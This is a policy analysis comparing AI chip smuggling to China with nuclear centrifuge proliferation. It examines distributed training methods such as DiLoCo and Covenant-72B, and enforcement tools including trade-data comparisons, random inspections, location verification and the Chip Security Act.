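where *e* is a number below one that allows for the losses from pooling. Twenty sites with 500 H100s each, running at 40 per cent of 989 trillion operations a second for 90 days, would give:

20 sites × 500 chips = 10,000 chips

10,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 = about 4.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second

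4.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 7.8 million seconds = about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, before pooling losses

That is three times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the buyer lost two of the sites, the other 18 would do about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth less than all 20.

A plant of 10,000 P2 centrifuges takes about a million parts. In the example, the 9,000 missing rotors are less than one per cent of that total, but they keep nine-tenths of the plant from running. Governments trying to hold back a centrifuge programme could therefore concentrate on the few items that were hardest to make, such as rotor steel, bellows and carbon fibre, and lose little if thousands of casings got through. A shipment of AI servers has no equivalent of the rotor, so an agency has to stop nine-tenths of the chips to take away nine-tenths of a buyer's compute.

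Substitution is also easier with chips. Three A100s can roughly replace one H100, but spare casings can't replace a missing rotor. A centrifuge builder who can't buy enough of a part must learn to make it, as Iran did with many of its components, which took years.

### Why training normally stays in one building

Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model makes slightly fewer errors. When groups of chips split the batch, they have to average their changes before any group can begin the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of changes takes up about 290 gigabytes if each change is stored as a 32-bit number.

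The cables inside a data centre can carry that amount in seconds, but an ordinary internet connection takes much longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that sites with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, in the usual way.

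Conventional training is also interrupted more often as clusters grow. Every group waits for all the others, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every 53 minutes.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way round the communication problem in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text, and trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps several hundred. It then compares its parameters with those it started from. If *θ* stands for the parameters of the shared starting copy and *θ*<sub>m</sub> for those of site *m* after its solo steps, the average change across *M* sites is

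Δ = [(*θ* − *θ*<sub>1</sub>) + (*θ* − *θ*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (*θ* − *θ*<sub>M</sub>)] / *M*.

The sites update the shared copy using Δ plus some momentum from earlier rounds, so that the model keeps moving in a direction that has already worked. They all then load the new copy and start again.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight groups of chips. The model performed as well as one trained in the usual way, and the groups exchanged 500 times less data. Later versions reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes, rounding them to a few bits, or sending different sections of the model at different times while the chips keep working.

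The copies diverge between exchanges, however, and their average is a little worse than one model trained on all the data. Drawing on later experiments, Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Epoch gets a rough factor of six for 10,000 sites by assuming that each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again. On that assumption, twenty sites need about 1.8 times as much, so the example's 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a single cluster.

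Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a model to estimate that training over slow connections requires about three times as much spending on hardware as training on a single cluster. Besides paying for the extra hardware, a smuggler would have to get all of it past the same controls.

Some work loses much less when it is split between sites. Developers now improve a trained model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. A site needs only a recent copy of the model to produce attempts, and only has to send back text. More than 800 machines in different places contributed to INTELLECT-2, a model from the American company Prime Intellect, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

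### Covenant-72B

The best test so far of pooling over ordinary connections is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI and the Montreal research institute Mila described in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call it the largest run of its kind, in both the size of the model and the compute used. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

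6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion = about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The chips belonged to volunteers, whom the developers paid through a cryptocurrency network. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join or leave at any time. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of about 17 per round and never more than 20.

Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. Its software then divided the changes to the model into blocks of 4,096, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded them to two bits. It saved whatever it left out and added it to the next round so that small changes weren't lost. This shrank the 290 gigabytes of changes to about 2. Because participants also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, they sent over 4,000 times less data than conventional training requires.

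Strangers may cheat, so the developers needed to check their work. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. If the contribution helped more on the other text, the validator gave the participant a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

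The exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect with a model a seventh of the size, had needed more than eight minutes for each exchange. But the batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues give imply that the B200s ran at only about a quarter of their rated 16-bit speed during the 20 minutes of computing in each round. If the twenty sites in the example did no better, they would produce about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before subtracting the losses from averaging.

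Covenant-72B was about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's model. It scored lower on tests of everyday reasoning, with 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag and 75.9 against 80.4 on WinoGrande.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training text differed as well as the method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully controlled. In the last stage of training, the developers switched to higher-quality text, including worked instructions, and the MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Without that stage, Covenant-72B would have scored below Meta's model on this test too. The run shows that pooling can produce a competent model of this size, but not how much better the same chips would have done in one building.

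The developers also had to extend the training schedule because fewer volunteers took part than planned. Late in the run, progress stalled until they made the shared copy change more slowly after each round.

Another limit is that every participant has to hold the whole model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a rival design from the company Macrocosmos that avoids this by splitting the model across individual chips. In mid-2026 the company used it to train Orion-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, on 48 A100s in five American data centres, at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in the same place. Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B, but it was trained on only 1.1 billion tokens before the company stopped the run to save money. The run used about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute, which was enough to test the method but far too little to produce a useful model. The memory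 limit matters mostly to volunteers anyway, because a site with hundreds of chips has room for a very large model.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates confuse training across several clusters with training that relies on community contributions. Covenant-72B was a community project. A company or government that controlled all its sites would have an easier job, since it would not need to attract volunteers or catch cheats and could pay for faster connections between them.

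### Mixed chips and lost sites

Google has tested pooling under a single owner. In April 2026 its researchers published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version of DiLoCo in which no site waits for the others. The method divides the model into 24 pieces. At every step, a central program collects one piece from whichever sites are ready, averages the copies and sends back the result while the sites carry on training. The average gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the program leaves it out, and when the site comes back, it copies the current state from another site.

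The researchers ran one test on two generations of Google's own AI chips, the TPU. The slowest sites were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added some artificial variation. When every site waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When the central program took whatever was ready, the chips never stood idle, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short pause to let slower sites catch up brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

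This matters to buyers who use several intermediaries and take whatever chips they can get. The goods in the prosecutions ranged from A100s to B200s. However, the published test only mixed chips from a single manufacturer, and Nvidia and Huawei chips may not combine as smoothly.

The results on lost sites come partly from simulation. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or about one failure every 26 seconds, and removed capacity from their real training runs at the corresponding rate. The simulated chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time when divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58 per cent in an ordinary run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and 27 per cent in one that had to stop each time. The trained models scored about the same as models trained without failures. The team used thousands of real chips at most,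 but the test supports the example's assumption that losing two sites of twenty sets the run back by about a tenth and doesn't ruin it.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same links. An ordinary data centre can get connections of that speed.

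### A thousandfold gap

All these runs are tiny compared with those of the leading developers. The largest training run whose size is publicly known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a leading model of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would be about 2,700 times as much as Covenant-72B. According to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands. The run in the worked example would be about 64 times the size of Covenant-72B, so any estimate of its losses is an extrapolation.

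The gap between training runs over the internet and frontier runs has narrowed since 2020, but may not have narrowed since late 2024. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier, and that these runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much about fifteen months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, though they fit Epoch's expectation that such projects won't catch up this decade.

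Epoch expects researchers to solve the bandwidth problem and thinks the hard part will be getting enough chips, which is also the smuggler's difficulty. Pooling software makes scattered chips more useful but doesn't add to their number, so Kryś and colleagues still regard export controls as a relevant tool.

There may already be enough smuggled chips for a very large training run. If the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is right, and each was as fast as an H100, they could together do about 4.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days before pooling losses, close to the total used to train Grok 4. But the chips presumably belong to many companies that bought them for their own use, and software can't make those companies lend them to a competitor. Covenant AI paid people to lend their chips, and a government could perhaps order companies to do so.

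### A centrifuge plant can be divided too

The contrast between chips and centrifuge parts is much weaker once the parts are assembled into working centrifuges. Separative work adds up across cascades just as FLOP add up across sites. In November 2007 Iran had 18 cascades of 164 machines at Natanz, and closing two of them would have removed a ninth of its capacity. A single cascade is more like a conventional training cluster, in which a fault in one place soon disturbs the rest.

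Cascades don't have to be in the same building, either. Operators can enrich uranium partly at one plant and further at another, as Iran did when it sent low-enriched uranium from Natanz to Fordow. By the formula for separative work, a programme that wants uranium at 90 per cent has done more than three-quarters of the work by the time it reaches 5 per cent.

Centrifuges are easier to split between sites than chips are. Two enrichment plants need only an occasional delivery between them and lose almost nothing by being apart, while two training sites have to exchange data throughout the run and still lose some of their compute. Until DiLoCo, AI training needed a single large site, which enrichment never did. Pooling by software has mostly removed that disadvantage.

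The remaining difference is that Pakistan, Libya and Iran had to acquire centrifuge parts, while a chip buyer acquires finished machines. The scarcest part limited how many centrifuges those countries could build. If the Khan network had been able to ship assembled P2 centrifuges, Libya could have started with the first few hundred. Each AI server adds to the buyer's total computing power, and a single one can already run an existing model or train a small one.

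Moving uranium between plants also leaves more evidence for inspectors than moving data between data centres. States under IAEA safeguards have to account for their uranium by weight, but nobody keeps a comparable record of data transfers.

### When one building is enough

A chip can't run on its own, so the scarcest input still limits each site. If a building holds 500 chips but has power for only 300, 200 are idle. Servers, network equipment, cooling and people to run them impose similar limits. But all these inputs are much easier to obtain than rotors. Buyers in China, for example, don't need a foreign front company to get electricity.

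The 10,000 H100s in the example also need a modest amount of power. At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, they draw about 12.5 megawatts, plus cooling. xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis has 350 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* An owner with all 10,000 chips in one country could put them in one hall and avoid the losses from pooling.

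A sensible owner would probably do this with chips that have already reached China. Iran had inspectors at Natanz and reasons to build a second, secret plant. A Chinese company has little reason to hide servers from American officials who can't visit without permission, unless its own government objects to the servers. So pooling is more useful for chips outside China, especially rented ones, which the customer has no right to move.

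The leading developers have even less need to pool chips across sites. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could complete over 20 such runs each month. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

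Skill is a constraint, although a smaller one than it was for centrifuges. Macrocosmos first tried its system in public in June 2025, with a model of 15 billion parameters, and Cruz admits it "fell over almost immediately". The company then ran about 750 experiments on smaller models before trying again at full size. But Google and Covenant AI have published their methods, whereas centrifuge designs were secret, and Covenant AI has also released its trained model.

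### Few makers and a vast legal market

Centrifuge parts came from workshops in many countries, most of which had competitors, whereas Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. All the server makers depend on the same few designers, which gives the United States and Taiwan more control over the supply of chips than any government had over the supply of vacuum pumps.

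China's own chipmakers face a problem much like a centrifuge builder's. They need processors, high-bandwidth memory and the equipment to join them, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips they can finish. American controls on high-bandwidth memory, in place since December 2024, take advantage of this. Huawei has nonetheless built a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the site's estimated capacity in November 2026 at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

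The large legal market for AI chips helps smugglers because their orders stand out less. Maraging steel rotor tubes had so few legitimate buyers that an order for 6,200 worried the Dutch economics ministry from the start. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon equal to about 15.7 million H100s. Five large American companies held around 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which leaves the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s with everyone else. The chips smuggled in 2024 would be about 3 per cent of that.

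It is also common for an unfamiliar company to want a lot of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at 20 to 30 per cent of the chips in use at the end of 2025. Most of the rest did other work for other customers, including recommendation systems and rented cloud computing. An order for 500 H100s from a new cloud company in Johor is routine for a compliance officer.

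The market is also growing so fast that a quantity that once looked suspicious soon looks ordinary. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, equivalent in computing capacity to 2 million H100s. That is 18 times Epoch's estimate of the capacity unaccounted for at Megaspeed.

### How quickly chips age

An old centrifuge is still useful for making a bomb. The retired Pakistani P1s that Khan sold to Libya could still have enriched uranium, and enriching enough for one weapon takes the same 4,800 separative work units (SWU) today as it did in 1978. With half as many machines, enrichment takes twice as long but produces uranium of the same quality.

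Delay greatly sets back a buyer who wants to compete at the frontier of AI. A chip works as well after three years as when it was new, but by then its owner's competitors will be training models with much more compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a collection of chips that could manage a tenth of a frontier training run one year could manage only a fiftieth the next. Losing six months to a seized shipment, a collapsed order or a search for a new intermediary would more than halve the buyer's compute relative to the frontier.

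Older chips remain useful, though. In mid-2026 an A100, a design from 2020, still rented for about $1.25 an hour, while a B200 rented for about $6.25 (about $50 for eight), by Cruz's figures. The B200 is about seven times as fast, so each operation cost only about 40 per cent more on the A100. Methods like Decoupled DiLoCo may also extend the life of old chips by letting them share a training run with new ones.

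Some buyers also don't need to keep up with the frontier. A military laboratory that wants a model to plan supplies or write malicious code needs one that meets a certain standard, however good the best models become. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of the drop comes from newer chips, but some comes from better models and software, which old chips can also run. A smuggled H100 may well be more useful to such a buyer in its third year than in its first.

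## How diverted goods are found and stopped

Seizing one shipment of AI servers deprives the buyer of only the chips in it, so a government that wants to limit the trade has to find a large share of all shipments and estimate how many it has missed. Officials and researchers can compare trade records, inspect or locate the chips, and persuade insiders to talk. Most of these methods have precedents in the nuclear cases.

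### Two countries' records of one trade

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, customs officers in both countries should record it. Smugglers have a strong reason to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia, which has required a permit to ship American AI chips onwards since 2025. They have less reason to misdescribe them on arrival, since selling such chips is legal in China. Comparing the two countries' figures may therefore reveal trade that one of them has missed.

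Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published this comparison for Epoch AI in September 2026. China recorded server imports from Malaysia worth $3.8 billion in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $281,000 for an eight-chip server, the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, the difference would be:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

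$3.2 billion ÷ $281,000 = about 11,400 servers

11,400 servers × 8 chips = about 91,000 chips

The gap could also have innocent causes. An importing country often records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where they went next. So a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could count as Malaysian in China's figures but not appear in Malaysia's exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Juniewicz therefore calls the pattern consistent with smuggling rather than proof of it.

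Two seizures show how such a gap could arise. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October officers stopped servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If either shipment had got through, Malaysia's export figures would have listed it under the wrong heading. The officers could act because Malaysia now has a permit law that covers these goods. It had no such law for SCOPE's centrifuge parts in 2004. But the October shipment was worth less than 0.5% of the $3.2 billion gap.

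Records of single shipments can sometimes identify a smuggler, which national totals cannot do. C4ADS, which had searched customs data for unknown Pakistani buyers in 2020, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so the method works best against careless exporters and would have missed the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport.

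### Tenders and advertisements

Because the buyers break no Chinese law, some leave public records. In an earlier project with the *New York Times*, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers that were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, reports that universities and research institutes obtained at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). The chips were often a small item in a large order, and the sellers were often regional dealers with no licence to sell Nvidia products.

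The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS argues that universities use their academic status to justify such purchases and hide their links with the military, much as an Iranian research centre once bought vacuum equipment in the name of Sharif University.

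But a tender does not show when a chip entered China. An A100 could have arrived lawfully before October 2022. Nvidia designed the A800 for the Chinese market and could sell it there until the October 2023 rules took effect. The quantities are also tiny, since 56 chips would fill only seven servers. The documents are more useful for identifying dealers, so that investigators can then trace their suppliers.

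Sellers also expose themselves, because customers have to be able to find them. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it had obtained chips from Malaysia. These offers don't prove that any chips were delivered, since a dealer may advertise goods it does not have, but they are a reason to look for AI servers on the routes that already carry ordinary chips to Russia.

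Chinese AI models may also contain evidence of the hardware used to build them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Even conclusive traces would not prove that the chips were smuggled, because the developer could have rented them in Malaysia.

### Estimating what nobody has found

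Epoch AI has tried to estimate the size of the whole trade, including undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and roughly 3 per cent of the world's. Diverting chips leaves evidence abroad, and selling them usually leaves evidence in China. Epoch made a separate estimate from each kind of evidence.

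Epoch's diversion estimate starts from the 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing. Epoch then reduces this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. For Company-1, Supermicro's customer, it assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, because the indictment says that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

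The model then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become public. Epoch's median for this rate is about 25 per cent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote has 10 to 60. With these assumptions the diversion route produces a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that about 130,000 of those in the original list survive the discounts. Keeping that number fixed shows how much depends on the rate:

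130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million

130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.80 = about 160,000

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch based its guess partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, 33 per cent. It chose a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can uncover years of earlier sales. The public also learns of cases late. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment appeared, and there may be other such cases.

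Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 dealers in July 2024 and spoke to 25. *New York Times* reporters found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch assumes that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

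Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Epoch acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the range. The combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, although Epoch trusts that estimate less. The narrower range would be justified only if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but both rely partly on the same news reports.

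Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, well within Epoch's range. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Zakaria started from the 2024 figures by Grunewald and Fist, whose method Epoch also borrowed. The Malaysian trade gap is more independent evidence. Its 91,000 chips would be about a fifth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch thinks were smuggled, a believable share for one route.

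Analysts of Iran's programme had better evidence than those tracking AI chips in China, where no foreign inspectors count servers. Inspectors counted the cascades at Natanz, and each cascade needed a roughly known number of pressure gauges.

### Checking chips at random

Outside China, inspectors could check a sample of chips and draw conclusions about the rest. In their 2023 paper for CNAS, Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a registry of every exported AI chip and its owner. Every two weeks, officials would pick chips from the registry at random. The owner of each selected chip would have to mail it to one of 30 American commercial offices around the world before there was time to bring a substitute out of China or Russia. Staff would check the chip's identity, look for tampering, and return it within a day or two.

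If *N* of the *S* chips in the registry are missing, the chance that a randomly chosen chip is where it should be is 1 − *N*/*S*. The chance that *n* chips all are is (1 − *N*/*S*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, BIS would therefore need

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

With 10,000 chips missing out of a million, and a required confidence of 90 per cent:

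*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = about 230 checks

Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year. If 3 per cent of the chips were missing, about the share that Epoch's median estimate implies for the whole world, the work would be lighter still:

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.97) = about 76 checks

This method works equally well when the chips are scattered, because the formula depends only on how many are missing. Finding evidence of 10,000 missing chips is as easy if they are in 500 halls as in one, and if 200 front companies bought them rather than one. Software that pools chips at many sites does not help to hide them either. Checking buyers is weaker in this respect, because a smuggler can split an order among several companies so that each purchase looks ordinary.

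A larger registry requires more checks if the aim is still to find 10,000 missing chips. BIS would need about 1,060 checks for a registry of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents not held by the five largest American owners, counting each as one chip.

The registry must also be complete. Inspectors select chips to check from the registry, so a smuggler can avoid inspection by buying unregistered ones. Gaps in the workshop records similarly left inspectors unsure about Iran's rotors.

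False identities would be just as damaging. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly moved real serial numbers onto dummy servers. If such fakes passed nine checks out of ten, the share of chips that inspectors could find missing would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and they would need about 2,300 checks instead of 230. If the fakes always passed, inspectors would not find the missing chips however many checks they made.

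The formula also treats every missing chip as suspicious. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 per cent of AI chips in heavily used data centres fail each year. If owners discarded those chips without telling BIS, 230 checks after a year would find about eleven chips missing because they had failed and only two because they had been smuggled. Owners would therefore have to report every loss and resale promptly, and investigators would still have to follow up any unexplained absences.

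### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification would let officials check a chip without handling it. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

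*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, so the chip could be in a data centre in Johor but not in China. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay the signal but can't make it travel faster. A slow answer proves little, since indirect cable routes and busy networks also add delay. Near the Chinese border, in northern Vietnam for example, the measurement may not show which country the chip is in unless there is a measuring server close by.

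The method also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Malaysia respond for a chip in China. A chip that is switched off or offline does not respond, but neither does a legitimately held chip still in its box while its building waits for power. A correct location also does not show who is using the chip, so chips that Chinese customers rent in Johor would pass the test. Location checks would work best combined with random inspections. Quick responses could clear most chips cheaply, and inspectors could then visit a sample of those that did not respond.

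*Tracking AI Chips*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location verification has become a key proposal for enforcing the controls. Nvidia already uses a form of it in Fleet Intelligence, a tool it announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

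On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud providers outside the United States to use tracking software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay and server data to judge whether the chips are in authorised places. This is a small start, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia is also checking its own customers, so the government would have to rely on it to report failures.

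Satellites reportedly tracked the containers later seized from the BBC China, but centrifuge parts such as rotors and casings could not transmit their own location, so this kind of tracking ended once someone unpacked them.

### Insiders and informants

The best information about nuclear smuggling came from people who took part in it. Western intelligence agencies knew which five containers to take from the BBC China because they had sources inside Khan's network. In the chip trade, one of Lui's alleged partners also told a Malaysian official where the servers had gone, and Sun has agreed to help prosecutors.

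Rewards could persuade more of them to speak, and earlier. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would have BIS pay people who report violations of the chip controls. There is no sign that Congress has passed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs the best-known American scheme of this kind and pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. American law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal export. For the $510 million worth of servers traced to China in the Supermicro case, the largest possible reward at those rates would be:

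$510 million × 2 × 0.3 = $306 million

Such a reward is more than a warehouse worker or a middle manager could hope to earn from smuggling, and it suits a trade whose known participants mostly want money. But the reward is a percentage of a penalty, so it depends on someone paying that penalty, and a front company may have no assets by the time officials find it. Rewards would therefore be most effective against schemes that involve an established manufacturer, dealer or cloud provider, which are also the schemes that move the most chips.

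Someone also has to follow up on tips, and the Dutch security service failed to follow up on Nico Zondag's warning about the steel tubes. Large rewards would bring in many false or malicious reports as well as good ones, so BIS would need staff to tell them apart.

### Trackers in the cargo

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker can lead investigators to the warehouse where one company hands the goods to another, a transfer that neither would record. Investigators do not need the chip manufacturer or the buyer to cooperate.

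Tracking devices help only with shipments that officials already suspect, and only while the device stays with the goods. The logistics company in the Supermicro case allegedly repacked the servers before sending them to China, so a tracker in the original boxes would have stayed behind. Investigators must also choose between seizing a shipment and waiting, as the agencies that watched Khan's network did, and they lose the servers if they wait until the shipment crosses into China.

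### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. In early December 2026, lawmakers were considering it, among other measures, for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which passes almost every year. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled for the first time that he supported a set of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

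*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. Companies would have to report any chip whose location they could not confirm, and any sign of tampering. The original bill allowed only 180 days for each of these steps.

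The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. It could move faster, but if the act became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones might not be until the end of 2030.

The choice of mechanism matters more than the timetable. The department could choose signals from the chip, inspections or statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement about where its chips are is only as reliable as the company, and front companies already exploit this weakness. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for. The Supermicro case supports this objection,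 since the dummy servers were allegedly ready for both inspections. Random inspections would need a registry of exported chips, which the bill would allow the department to keep but not require.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. But it has since imposed a similar check on its own customers, so it is now hard to argue that basic tracking cannot work. The association's doubts may still apply to more secure versions, which would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

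### Paying for enforcement

BIS would need more money for almost all of this. In 2023 Fist and Grunewald wrote that its core budget for export controls had grown by only about 2.5 per cent after inflation since 2020, although the chip rules had greatly increased its workload. They asked Congress for about $57 million more a year, with some $45 million for modernising enforcement and $10–12 million for the registry and random inspections.

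Most of the cost of inspections would be a fixed $9.9 million for staff. Each check would add only about $200, so increasing the number of checks from 500 to 5,000 a year would raise the total from about $10.9 million to $11.8 million. The whole $57 million is less than 2 per cent of the unexplained trade between Malaysia and China in 2024 and 2025.

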